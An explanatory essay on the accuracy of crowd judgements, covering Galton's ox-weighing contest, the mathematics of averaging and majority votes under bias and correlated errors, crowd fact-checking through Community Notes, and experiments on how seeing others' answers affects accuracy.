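# The accuracy of crowds in theory and in practice

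## What counts as an accurate crowd

The wisdom of crowds is the common finding that when many people judge the same thing separately, their combined answer is often closer to the truth than most of the individual answers. Combining the answers is called aggregation, and it usually means taking a mean, a median (the middle answer when all the answers are in order) or a majority vote. Statisticians, psychologists and political theorists have studied the effect for more than a century. Since 2021, social media companies have also begun to use it by letting users decide which posts need a correction, a job they used to leave to their own staff and to professional fact-checkers.

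The standard example comes from the 1906 West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth, where visitors could pay sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The best guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards, discarded 13 as defective or illegible, and put the remaining 787 in order. Galton (1907) reported in *Vox Populi* that the middle guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198. The middle guess was therefore 9 pounds, or 0.8 per cent, too high.

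Both of those weights are slightly wrong. The econometrician Kenneth Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, found from Galton's working papers that the median guess was 1,208 pounds and the true weight 1,197, so the median missed by 11 pounds. Galton had miscopied the weight in his draft, noticed or was told that the subtraction did not work, and then corrected the wrong number. The mean of all the guesses was 1,197 pounds, exactly the true weight. Galton published that mean three weeks after the article, in reply to a reader who had asked about it, but did not remark on its accuracy. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, still give the uncorrected figures of 1,207 and 1,198.

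The same 787 cards give an error of 11 pounds or none, depending on how one combines them, and this matters more than a slip of a pound or two. Galton preferred the median on democratic grounds, since a majority of the voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. Dietrich and List point out that a few guesses of zero or a million pounds would also have changed the mean but not the median. The results of one contest don't show which method is better in general.

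It is also unclear who was in this crowd. A reader from Cornwall, F. H. Perry-Coste, objected that most people who enter such competitions are butchers, farmers and others who work with cattle, and that Galton had therefore measured the voice of experts (*vox expertorum*). In the same letters column, Galton (1907) replied that 800 competitors were too many to all be experts and that some of the guesses were too wild. But he conceded that he had no facts to test this, and suggested that future cards include a line for the competitor's occupation.

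The ox owes much of its present fame to the journalist James Surowiecki, in *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), who opens the book with it. (He attaches Galton's pleased remark about "the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment" to the mean. Galton had written it about the median.) Surowiecki names four conditions for a wise crowd:

- Diversity of opinion: each person has some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of the known facts.
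- Independence: people do not take their opinions from those around them, so that one person's error gives no information about another's.
- Decentralisation: people can specialise and draw on local knowledge.
- Aggregation: some mechanism turns the private judgements into a collective one.

The Plymouth competition seems to have met these conditions fairly well. Each competitor filled in a separate card, and a butcher and a clerk would have approached the guess differently. The list is a journalist's summary, however, not a theorem. Surowiecki also requires that the guesses contain some information. A large and varied group of people who knew nothing about oxen would have none to combine.

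### Three yardsticks

The most direct way to score a crowd is by the distance between its answer and the true one, but that distance means little until it is compared with the errors of individuals. The crowd's error of eleven pounds is impressive only because about half of the competitors missed by 35 pounds or more. Jack Soll, a professor at Duke University, asks his classes how many dollars' worth of nickels will fit into a 1.5-litre water bottle. According to Fuqua School of Business' *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, the guesses run from $20 to $2,000 and the right answer is $69. The class average comes to $70, while the average student misses by $45. When a question has only two possible answers, such as whether a headline is true or false, there is no distance to measure, so the score is the share of questions the crowd gets right.

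Classroom demonstrations deserve some suspicion because people presumably retell the ones that came out well. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) makes this criticism of the subject as a whole, arguing that much of the evidence consists of anecdotes, including the one about the ox.

A crowd's estimate can also be ranked against its own members' guesses. The finance professor Jack Treynor once asked a class of 56 to guess the number of beans in a jar. There were 850, the group's estimate was 871, and, as Surowiecki tells it, only one student came closer. This can be a demanding test, but a median that beats only half the guesses is no evidence that the crowd knows anything. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* explains that a median is always at least as accurate as half the guesses, even in a crowd that knows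 nothing about the question. If the truth lies above the median, everybody who guessed below the median is further from the truth than the median is. If the truth lies below, the same holds for everybody who guessed above. A mean has no such guarantee, because a few wild guesses can move it a long way.

A stricter test compares the crowd with the winner. Only one competitor at Plymouth guessed 1,197 pounds, so the mean tied for first place. The median did less well, since Galton's table shows that roughly one competitor in ten came closer. Surowiecki argues that nobody can pick the winner beforehand. If the jar experiment is repeated ten times, he says, different students will come first each time, while the group stays near the top. That is a reasonable argument, but it concerns the same people over many questions, and a single jar is no evidence for it. Rank also doesn't show the size of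 the error. If everyone in a room underestimates a distance by about half, the crowd's estimate may be better than nearly all of theirs and still be far too low.

Distance and rank both need a known answer, such as the measured weight of the ox. A post about what a new law will do to small farmers cannot be checked against a measurement like that. For such claims, researchers who study crowd verification, the checking of factual claims by many members of the public rather than by professionals, often measure the crowd's agreement with experts, who are usually professional fact-checkers.

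Agreement with experts is a weaker measure of accuracy than the other two because it treats every disagreement as the crowd's mistake, even when the crowd is right. A crowd can therefore match the experts but never beat them. Fact-checkers also sometimes disagree with one another. The crowd's score then depends on whose verdict the researcher chose, and nobody, including the experts, can agree with every fact-checker. Researchers can still test whether the crowd agrees with an expert about as often as a second expert would, although the crowd and the expert can agree and both be wrong.

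That comparison measures resemblance, and without a known answer it cannot be used to calculate the size of an error or to rank accuracy.

Some questions never get a known answer. Surowiecki gives the example of where to build a public swimming pool, and counts it among the problems that crowds can solve because some sites are plainly better than others. He may be right, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that the crowd had chosen badly. Whether a post is misleading falls somewhere between the ox's weight and the pool's site. It usually involves both facts that someone can check and a judgement about what readers will take from the post. Forecasts are easier to assess because the event later settles the answer, and anyone can then measure how far off the crowd was.

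### Capacity and realised performance

All 787 competitors at Plymouth judged the same ox. Online, people usually choose what to judge, can often see what others have said, and leave a great deal unjudged. We therefore need to distinguish a crowd's capacity from its realised performance. Capacity is the accuracy of the crowd's combined judgement when every member independently judges the questions they are given. Realised performance is the accuracy of the verdicts the crowd issues in practice, together with the share of questions on which it issues one.

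A hypothetical crowd is given 1,000 claims. It rules on 100 of them, gets 95 right, and gives no verdict on the other 900. Its verdicts are 95 per cent accurate, but only 9.5 per cent of the claims received a correct verdict. A description of how a crowd performs in practice needs both numbers.

To measure the crowd's capacity, which neither number does, a researcher would have to ask the members separately about all 1,000 claims and combine their answers. The 95 correct verdicts are consistent with very different results. If the combined answers were right on 800 claims, the crowd could have settled far more than it did, and the fault would lie in whatever kept it from reaching a verdict. If they were right on only 550, the 100 claims it settled were the easy ones. The crowd would have done little better than a coin toss on the rest, so its failure to reach verdicts on them did no great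 harm.

A crowd should not necessarily rule on more items. With a capacity of 800 in 1,000, a crowd that ruled on everything would issue 200 wrong verdicts, compared with the cautious crowd's 5. Which is preferable depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict, and accuracy alone does not determine that.

The choice of questions can also spoil comparisons between crowds and individuals. On the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, stuck contestants could telephone a knowledgeable friend or poll the studio audience. Surowiecki reports that the audience was right 91 per cent of the time and the friends almost 65 per cent. He grants that the two did not always face the same questions, but thinks it unlikely that the audience had the easier ones. That possibility is hard to dismiss, though, because the contestants chose which questions to put to the audience and which to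 a friend.

### Community Notes

Much of the evidence on crowd verification comes from Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, formerly Twitter. Users who have signed up as contributors can propose a note, a short correction or piece of context, on a misleading post. Other contributors, the raters, then judge whether the note is helpful. According to X, the public sees the note under the post only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful, which gives it helpful status. Under this bridging rule, raters who usually disagree must both find the note helpful, and a formula identifies such raters from their past ratings. Many notes can therefore go unseen, and a post may have no visible note because it is accurate, because nobody looked at it, or because the raters didn't agree. Coverage is the share of false or misleading posts that receive a visible note.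 Helpful status records agreement about helpfulness among raters who usually disagree, so researchers have to check by other means whether the visible notes are also accurate.

Twitter announced the programme on 25 January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Keith Coleman, a vice president at the company, wrote in a blog post that it had "the potential to respond quickly when misleading information spreads" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021). Dwoskin (2021), in *Twitter’s Birdwatch pilot is an experiment in using crowdsourcing to police misinformation*, put the pilot at about 1,000 users. Rappler's *Twitter’s Birdwatch forum lets users add context to misleading posts* describes notes that appeared only on a separate site, which was open only to users in the United States. The programme spread widely in 2023 under its present name, Community Notes. X publishes the algorithm and the data, which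 largely explains why researchers have studied this crowd much more closely than others.

Meta announced its own version for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in March 2025, and has ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. The design is close to X's. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a note may run to 500 characters and must link to a source, a contributor's ratings start to count after the first ten, and a note appears on the post only if raters agree enough. In September 2026 Meta began testing the system in 16 Latin American countries, including Mexico, Argentina and Venezuela. Until then, the company had listed only the United States, as Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Meta expands Community Notes to Latin America*. People in the 16 countries can sign up as contributors, but Meta will not publish notes there, or move away from professional fact-checkers, until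 it is confident that the product works. According to an Adobe marketing guide, the idea has also appeared on TikTok.

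## Why combining judgements removes some errors and not others

At Plymouth some competitors guessed too high and others too low, and in the mean of the 787 cards those errors cancelled out to the nearest pound. If every competitor had guessed 50 pounds higher, the mean would have been 50 pounds too high, and adding a thousand more competitors with the same tendency would not have improved it. How much a crowd gains from aggregation therefore depends on how much of its members' error is individual and how much is shared. The mathematics behind this is short, and some popular claims about crowds are misreadings of it.

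### An identity for averages

Suppose three people guess that a 100-metre tower is 80, 110 and 125 metres tall. Their mean guess is 105 metres, so the crowd is off by 5 metres, while its members are off by 20, 10 and 25. Statisticians usually square errors before averaging them, so that overestimates and underestimates count alike and large errors count heavily. The squared individual errors are 400, 100 and 625, which average 375. The crowd's squared error is 25. The difference, 350, equals the variance of the three guesses, which is their average squared distance from their mean, (625 + 25 + 400) / 3.

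The same relation holds for any set of estimates:

squared error of the mean = average squared individual error − variance of the estimates

If x is one person's estimate, c is the mean of all the estimates and θ is the truth, then that person's error, x − θ, equals (x − c) + (c − θ). Squaring this gives (x − c)² + (c − θ)² + 2(x − c)(c − θ). Averaging over everyone removes the last term, because c − θ is the same for every person and the differences x − c add up to zero. The average squared individual error is therefore the variance of the estimates plus the squared error of the mean, so the squared error of the mean equals the average squared individual error minus the variance.

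Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this the diversity prediction theorem and writes it as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". Since diversity here is a variance, it is never negative, so the mean's squared error can't exceed the average squared error of the members. This holds without any assumptions, even for crowds that are biased, ignorant or copying from one another, so it is little help in judging whether a particular crowd is accurate.

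A more diverse crowd is not necessarily more accurate, though Page's name for the identity can suggest otherwise, because its members may also be less accurate individually. If the third person had guessed 155 metres instead of 125, diversity would rise from 350 to 950, but the average squared individual error would rise even more, from 375 to 1,175, and the crowd's error would triple from 5 metres to 15. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, examined the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's survey of professional forecasters and found that the crowd's error tended to be larger when the forecasts were more varied. This is consistent with the identity. Presumably some quantities are hard to forecast, so the forecasts of them are both more varied and less accurate.

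*Collective Error = Average Individual Error*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues instead that the guarantee comes from the choice of squared error and has no bearing on whether to defer to the majority. The mean does no worse than the average member when the penalty is convex, meaning that each further metre of error adds at least as much to the penalty as the metre before. Some real penalties are not convex. Suppose a guess wins a prize only if it is within 5 metres of the truth, which is 100 metres. If three people guess 100, 100 and 130, two of them win, but their mean of 110 loses. The review *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* (2017) warns that with such penalties the average opinion can do worse than a randomly chosen member.

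### Bias, spread and correlation

The identity describes guesses that people have already made. Predicting how a crowd will do requires a model of where its errors come from. A simple one gives everybody the same bias b, a tendency to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, and adds to it an individual error with variance σ². The correlation between any two people's individual errors is ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss by the same amount in the same direction. For a crowd of n people,

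expected squared error of the mean = b² + σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

Everybody has the same b, so averaging leaves it unchanged, and this gives the first term. The second term is the variance of the average, which is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by n². There are n variances of σ² each, and n(n − 1) ordered pairs of people with a covariance of ρσ² each, so the sum is nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

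When ρ is 0, the second term is σ²/n, which approaches 0 as the crowd grows. When ρ is positive, the term is the sum of (1 − ρ)σ²/n, which shrinks as the crowd grows, and ρσ², which does not. At ρ = 0.2, the variance cannot fall below 0.2σ². Averaging five independent judgements gives the same variance, so even an unlimited crowd does no better than five independent judges. In general, the average of n correlated judgements has the same variance as the average of n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones, and this number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

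| Judges in the crowd | Worth at ρ = 0.05 | Worth at ρ = 0.2 | Worth at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 4.98 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 5 | 2 |

At ρ = 0.2, the first ten judges provide more than two thirds of the crowd's maximum gain in this sense, and going from a hundred judges to a thousand adds almost nothing. Clemen and Winkler studied such ceilings in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) and called them "remarkably low".

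Bias is worse, because averaging more people's judgements does not reduce it at all. Suppose the bias b is 10 and the standard deviation σ is 30. One person's typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is then about 32. Averaging a hundred people's judgements reduces it to 10.4 if their errors are independent, and to 16.9 if their errors have a correlation of 0.2. With the same correlation, a million people reduce it only to 16.7. Even with independent errors, it cannot fall below 10, however many people are added.

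A large group can also look more trustworthy than it is. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose training was so similar that their leanings correlate at 0.9. The random variation in their average score falls to 0.29 of one evaluator's, so the panel would give much the same score if it met again. But averaging their scores reduces the effect of their leanings only as much as averaging about 1.1 evaluators with independent leanings would.

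A shared bias and a correlated error both push everyone the same way, so nobody can tell them apart on a single question. Over many questions the difference shows, because a bias keeps its direction while correlated errors change direction from one question to the next. Someone who has seen enough past answers can therefore correct for a bias, but not for correlated errors. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* describes a study in which crowds underestimated what every film would earn. Raising their estimates made them considerably more accurate on films that had not been used to measure the bias.

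*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* gives some idea of how large b is in practice. It reports three experiments in which people guessed how many candies a jar held, how long a strip of paper was and how many pages a book had. The mean guess was off by 16.5 per cent for the candies, 1.8 per cent for the strip and 28.4 per cent for the pages. The best individual in each experiment was off by 2 per cent or less. These are only three experiments, but they suggest that the small values of b for the paper strip and the ox may be exceptions.

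People in a crowd can have different biases, and these can cancel. If half the crowd estimates 10 units too high and the other half 10 too low, the mean is correct. This is the arithmetical case for a politically balanced crowd, one that gives equal numbers or equal weight to the main political sides. If the weights are 70 to 30 instead, the mean is off by 4. The biases must also be equal and opposite, which nobody can assume for any particular claim, and balancing does not remove a mistake that both sides make.

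The formula assumes that σ² is a stable number, which isn't true for some quantities. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 40 panels, totalling 698 experts, who had estimated 586 quantities from their own fields. The true values are now known. The experts' percentage errors were so extreme that the running average never settled, because still larger errors kept appearing as Cooke included more forecasts. By this measure, the mean of a panel's central estimates was barely better than the estimate of a randomly chosen expert, and larger panels did slightly worse than small ones. This is an argument against using the mean, but not the median, for quantities that span many orders of magnitude.

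### Majority votes

Yes-or-no answers can't be averaged like numerical estimates, so groups usually combine them by majority vote. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out in 1785 when voting improves accuracy. The modern version of his theorem, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that voters are independent and that each has the same probability of judging correctly, called competence, which is greater than one half. Under those conditions, the probability that the majority is right increases with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

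If 11 people vote independently and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right whenever at least six of them are. The chance that exactly six are right is 22.1 per cent, seven 23.6, eight 17.7, nine 8.9, ten 2.7 and all eleven 0.4. These add up to about 75 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for one voter. With 101 voters, the majority has about a 98 per cent chance of being right.

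*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) explains why larger groups are more accurate by considering what happens when two voters join a group with an odd number of members. They can change the result only if the group was split by a single vote and both vote against its majority. If that majority was wrong, they correct it when both are right, which has probability p², where p is the probability that a voter is right. If the majority was right, they overturn it when both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². Narrow right majorities are somewhat more common than narrow wrong ones, by a ratio of p to 1 − p, but this only partly offsets the difference between the squares. Overall, the new voters correct wrong majorities more often than they overturn right ones, by a ratio of p to 1 − p. When p is 0.6, going from one voter to three raises accuracy from 60 to 64.8 per cent.

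When each voter is less than 50 per cent likely to be right, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. Each new pair of voters is then more likely to turn a correct majority into a wrong one than the reverse. If each voter is right 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 25 per cent of the time with 11 voters and about 2 per cent with 101. So if most people believe a plausible but false rumour, a vote among more of them is more likely to reach the wrong verdict.

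When voters are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, Condorcet's jury theorem also requires far larger groups than its reputation suggests. If each voter has a 51 per cent chance of being right, the majority of a group of 101 is right about 58 per cent of the time. Raising that to 98 per cent takes around 10,000 voters, whereas 101 are enough if each has a 60 per cent chance of being right.

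The result also depends on Condorcet's assumption that everyone is equally competent. If one person with a competence of 0.9 votes with two people at 0.6, the majority is right 79 per cent of the time, while the expert alone would be right 90 per cent of the time. It takes about 40 independent voters at 0.6 to match the expert. The *Jury Theorems* entry notes that if each added voter is sufficiently less competent than those before, the majority's accuracy can fall towards that of a coin toss.

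### Why secret voting does not make people independent

Condorcet's theorem implies that the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be right if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong and votes independently. Large electorates do make mistakes, so at least one of these premises must usually be false. Independence is the obvious one to doubt. A secret ballot doesn't guarantee it, even though it stops voters from seeing one another's votes.

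People who judge separately can still make the same error if they rely on the same evidence. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) imagine an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer in the security camera footage. Even if the jurors never talk to one another and vote by ballot, nearly all of them will reach the same wrong conclusion because they have all watched that footage. A juror who reaches the right conclusion probably overlooked the resemblance.

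In statistical terms, the footage is a common cause. If one juror was wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the next juror is more likely to be wrong too. The two errors are correlated although neither caused the other. Other common causes include a hot courtroom, which makes everybody judge worse, and a shared language or education, which can steer people towards the same mistake. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* gives the example of schoolchildren who have all learned from the same textbook which mushrooms are safe to eat, so that polling the whole class is hardly better than asking one child.

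The truth itself can be a common cause of jurors' errors. If guilt is easier to recognise than innocence, jurors will tend to be right together when the defendant is guilty and wrong together when the defendant is innocent.

People who see each other's answers may influence one another directly, but a crowd can avoid that by voting in secret. Common causes, which affect many people's judgements at once, are much harder to avoid. On a social network, everyone who judges a misleading post has read that post, and many will have seen the same few search results about it.

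### The tension between independence and competence

The standard way to deal with common causes in probability theory is to hold them fixed. Here, that means considering only trials with this footage, this alibi and this room temperature. The remaining differences between jurors are private, such as who was hungry, tired or distracted, and it is reasonable to treat them as independent. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept this approach but show that if independence holds only within each particular case, Condorcet's conclusion requires jurors to be more often right than wrong within each particular case too. Jurors fail this requirement in the case of the look-alike defendant, where each juror's competence is far below one half.

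We could instead count how often a juror is right across all trials, in most of which the evidence points to the correct verdict. A typical juror is then more often right than wrong, so competence is plausible again. But the quality of the evidence varies from trial to trial and affects all the jurors at once, so independence fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. They argue that real decisions almost never satisfy both conditions, though one can invent cases that do. I think this is the most useful result in the literature on jury theorems, because it explains why a mathematically correct theorem describes large crowds so badly.

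The competence-sensitive jury theorem keeps the assumption of independence but weakens the assumption of competence. It holds the common causes fixed and lets competence vary from question to question. It requires only a tendency to competence, which means that competence is above one half by any given margin at least as often as it is below one half by the same margin. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as a competence of 0.3. Under these premises, larger groups are still more accurate than smaller ones, but their accuracy approaches a limit below certainty: the share of questions on which the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the share on which they favour neither side.

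Suppose each person has a 60 per cent chance of being right on 80 per cent of questions and a 40 per cent chance on the other 20 per cent, where the evidence is misleading. An individual is then right on 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56 per cent of all questions. The majority in a very large group is almost always right on the ordinary questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones, so its accuracy approaches 80 per cent. Someone who measured the 56 per cent and assumed that judgements were independent would expect the majority's accuracy to approach 100 per cent.

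| Voters | Accuracy if independent at 0.56 | Accuracy with misleading questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 11 | 66% | 65% |
| 101 | 89% | 79% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80% |

With 11 voters the two columns are nearly the same, so an experiment on small groups could easily miss the problem. It would also be hard to spot from the correlation between any two voters' correctness, which is only 0.026 in this example. Most researchers would regard that as negligible.

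On yes-or-no questions, electorates with the same pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracy, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) points out. The majorities in three invented crowds, for example, differ widely in accuracy, even though in each crowd individuals are right 56 per cent of the time and the correlation between two voters is 0.026.

| Competence on different questions | Accuracy of a huge majority |
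|---|---|
| 0.64 on half, 0.48 on half | 50% |
| 0.6 on 80 per cent, 0.4 on 20 per cent | 80% |
| About 0.69 on 28 per cent, 0.51 on 72 per cent | 100% |

Combining judgements does not remove the errors that arise when voters' competence drops below one half. According to a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026), as a crowd grows, the error rate of its majority approaches the probability that the voters' shared circumstances push their competence below one half. Whether competence drops to 0.48 or to 0.1, a large enough crowd will reach the wrong verdict. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong* describes the worst case, in which everybody knows the answer to half of the questions and just under half of the people know the answer to the rest, so individuals are right about 75 per cent of the time and the majority only 50 per cent.

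The crowd in the top row of the table violates the tendency to competence. Its accuracy rises to about 67 per cent with 101 voters, then falls towards 50 as more join. Whether this premise holds depends on where the questions come from. Dietrich and Spiekermann find it plausible for courts because most trials have mainly sound evidence. It is less obviously true of posts that people flag for checking, since a false claim that fools nobody is unlikely to spread far enough to be flagged. If that conjecture is right, the theorem does not apply to those posts.

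New members can raise the limit on a group's accuracy if they bring new evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient. Each additional doctor contributes new information, unlike an additional juror, who only interprets the same testimony. The tests still have a common cause, because something about the patient's body may make all of them unreliable.

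### How often people are wrong together

The correlations in these examples are invented. Measured ones are harder to find, because researchers need many people to answer the same questions and a known answer to each. Much of the older evidence comes from expert panels assembled by Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands. In *Expert Aggregation with Dependence*, Kallen and Cooke (2002) recorded whether each expert's central estimate was above or below the true value, then calculated how strongly the direction of error correlated between experts. The average correlation was about 0.55 in a panel of eight for a joint study by the European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and 0.32 among five investment managers who estimated office rents in Dutch cities.

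The nuclear panel also had a shared bias. Each of the eight experts underestimated more often than they overestimated. All eight underestimated on 8 of the 23 questions, whereas independent experts with the same individual leanings would all have underestimated on fewer than one question.

In other panels, Kallen and Cooke could reject independence in only about half of the cases, which they considered a weaker sign of dependence than many people would have expected. But most of the panels that passed had answered few questions, and a test based on few questions can miss even a strong correlation. Cooke's later analysis of 40 larger panels found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. This figure is based on where the true values fell within each expert's stated range of uncertainty, so the formula for averages applies only approximately. By that formula, a panel of unlimited size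 would be roughly as accurate as between two and three independent experts. *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) examined the whole Delft database and found that, in the studies where experts' errors were correlated, models that allowed for the correlation produced better forecasts.

Experts in one field share training and literature, so they may be an extreme case. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, a paper mainly about teams of AI agents, analysed three much larger sets of human judgements:

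- CIFAR-10H, in which 2,571 people labelled 10,000 images.
- CREMA-D, in which 2,442 people judged the emotion that somebody portrayed in each of 7,442 clips.
- The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, with 6,608 forecasters and 497 questions that events have since settled.

Three people who judged the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as three independent people with the same accuracy would have been. The ratio was 2.7 for both the emotions and the forecasts.

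The ratio of 39 partly reflects how rarely people mislabel an image. If readers mislabel 5 per cent of photographs and err independently, three of them will all be wrong on one photograph in 8,000. Now suppose that one photograph in ten is so blurred that half of all readers mislabel it, and that nobody mislabels the others. Each reader's error rate is still 5 per cent, but three readers will all be wrong on one photograph in 80, or 100 times as often. On a task where people are wrong 40 per cent of the time, the ratio cannot exceed 6.25, because three independent people would all be wrong on 6.4 per cent of items, and three people cannot all be wrong more often than each of them is. The 39 and the 2.7 therefore do not show that image labellers' errors depend on one another more than forecasters' errors do.

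Good judges tend to get the same questions wrong. Among the most accurate tenth of forecasters, all three members of a trio were wrong on 2.95 per cent of questions, about 20 times the 0.15 per cent expected if their errors were independent. Three of these forecasters were all wrong about as often as 1.6 independent ones would be. Across the three datasets, choosing more accurate judges made joint failures between 1.6 and 3.8 times rarer, whereas independent errors would have made them between 2.7 and 46 times rarer.

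The crowd with 20 per cent misleading questions would have a ratio of only 1.1, and that was enough to cap its majority's accuracy at 80 per cent. The measured ratios do not translate directly into such a cap, because three people can give an image three different wrong labels, which leaves no wrong majority, and joint errors on hard questions do limited damage if most people still get those questions right. Beaumaster and Schrater also chose this analysis after seeing the data, and none of the three tasks involved checking political claims. Still, the ratios rule out the independence that Condorcet's theorem needs for all three tasks.

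Dependence also makes forecasters more likely to be right together. In trios drawn from the most accurate third, all three forecasters were right on 64.5 per cent of questions, compared with the 55.5 per cent expected if their answers were independent, because easy questions are easy for everybody.

Forecasters who had the same training, a suspected common cause of error, were wrong together no more often than those who had different training. The tournament's organisers had assigned the training at random. Pairs from the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams, although the teams may not have been formed at random.

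## What happens when people see each other's answers

The comparison between forecasters on the same team and on different teams is only weak evidence about the effect of seeing other people's answers. A better test gives everybody the same questions and decides at random who sees what.

In *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* (2019), Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues ran such a test with 1,000 questions, 20 on each of 50 subjects. The subjects included dog breeds, country populations, product prices and whether stories about a US election were real. Over three weeks, 1,707 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, gave about 510,000 answers. The crowd's answer was the median for numerical questions and the most popular option for multiple-choice ones.

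When people did not see each other's answers, the crowd ranked near the 65th percentile of individuals on a typical question (the 66th for numerical questions and the 60th for multiple choice). This is a modest advantage, but the multiple-choice figure is partly an effect of ties. If 80 out of 100 people pick the right option and so does the crowd, the crowd ties with those 80 and ranks at the 60th percentile, even though its answer is correct.

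Over all 20 questions on a subject, the crowd ranked much higher, at about the 86th percentile. The people who beat it on one question were often not the people who beat it on the next. Surowiecki said the same about jars of beans, and these results are solid evidence for it. The gain was smaller when a subject had real experts. The crowd's average rank on single questions was the 62nd percentile for both product prices and country populations. Over the whole subject, its rank rose by 32 points for prices, where hardly anybody was consistently good, but by only 13 for populations, where some people kept beating the crowd.

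### Why a running consensus lowered accuracy

Those results come from a control group. Simoiu and colleagues randomly assigned other participants to see either the three most recent answers, three answers from the most confident people so far, or the running consensus before they answered. The consensus was the median so far for a numerical question and the three most popular options, in order, for a multiple-choice question. On average, more than 100 people answered each question in each condition.

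| What people saw | Crowd's rank, numerical | Average relative error, numerical | Crowd's rank, multiple choice | Correct, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66 | 0.22 | 60 | 72% |
| Three most recent answers | 69 | 0.17 | 60 | 72% |
| Three most confident answers | 67 | 0.16 | 59 | 71% |
| Running consensus | 63 | 0.19 | 57 | 67% |

Only the running consensus changed the crowd's rank by a statistically significant amount, and the change was for the worse. On the 600 multiple-choice questions, the share of correct answers fell from 72 to 67 per cent, or about 30 more wrong answers. The harm is less clear on numerical questions, where the crowd's rank fell but its average relative error was 0.19, lower than the control group's 0.22. Perhaps the consensus prevented a few very large errors while making many ordinary answers slightly worse.

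The first three people to answer each question did so without seeing anyone else's answers, so chance alone decided whether the early answers were good or bad. After a bad start, the crowds that saw the most recent or the most confident answers recovered, but the crowd that saw the consensus did not. Simoiu and colleagues conclude that people anchored on the consensus, even though the screen also showed how many answers it was based on.

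The way each display changes over time probably explains much of the difference. If the first three answers are far too low, the fourth person sees a low median and answers lower than they otherwise would. That answer is then included in the median the fifth person sees, and so on. In the condition with recent answers, the first three disappear from the screen once three more people have answered. Seeing three separate answers also lets people see disagreement, which a single median doesn't show.

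In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) asked 216 people to estimate quantities, then showed them either other people's estimates or the average of those estimates. People moved further towards the average than towards the separate estimates, and further still when the average included more people. Yet their accuracy improved about equally in both cases. Everyone had already given a private estimate, so an early mistake could not spread through the first round. Simoiu's participants, by contrast, saw the consensus before they answered.

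### Narrower opinions

The best-known argument for hiding people's answers from each other comes from an experiment at ETH Zürich, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). In the experiment, 144 students in groups of 12 answered six questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for every estimate close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw nothing, the group's mean, or everyone's estimates, depending on the condition.

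Many students got the order of magnitude wrong, so a few huge guesses dominated the ordinary mean. Switzerland had 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, but the mean guess was 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore used the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and gives huge ones much less weight. The geometric mean of the density guesses was 132.

Students who saw other people's estimates moved closer together, but the error of the group's geometric mean did not fall significantly. Lorenz and colleagues say this undermined the crowd's wisdom, which is too strong. The identity for averages also holds for logarithms, so if the variance falls while the crowd's error stays the same, the average squared individual error must fall by the same amount as the variance. Seeing other answers therefore made students more accurate on average and left the crowd about as accurate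 as before.

Two other findings are more worrying. The truth ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates, so someone who consulted the whole group and trusted its agreement would have been more easily misled. Students also became more confident. Some of this added confidence was justified because the average student had become more accurate, though Lorenz and colleagues regard it as false because the group had not.

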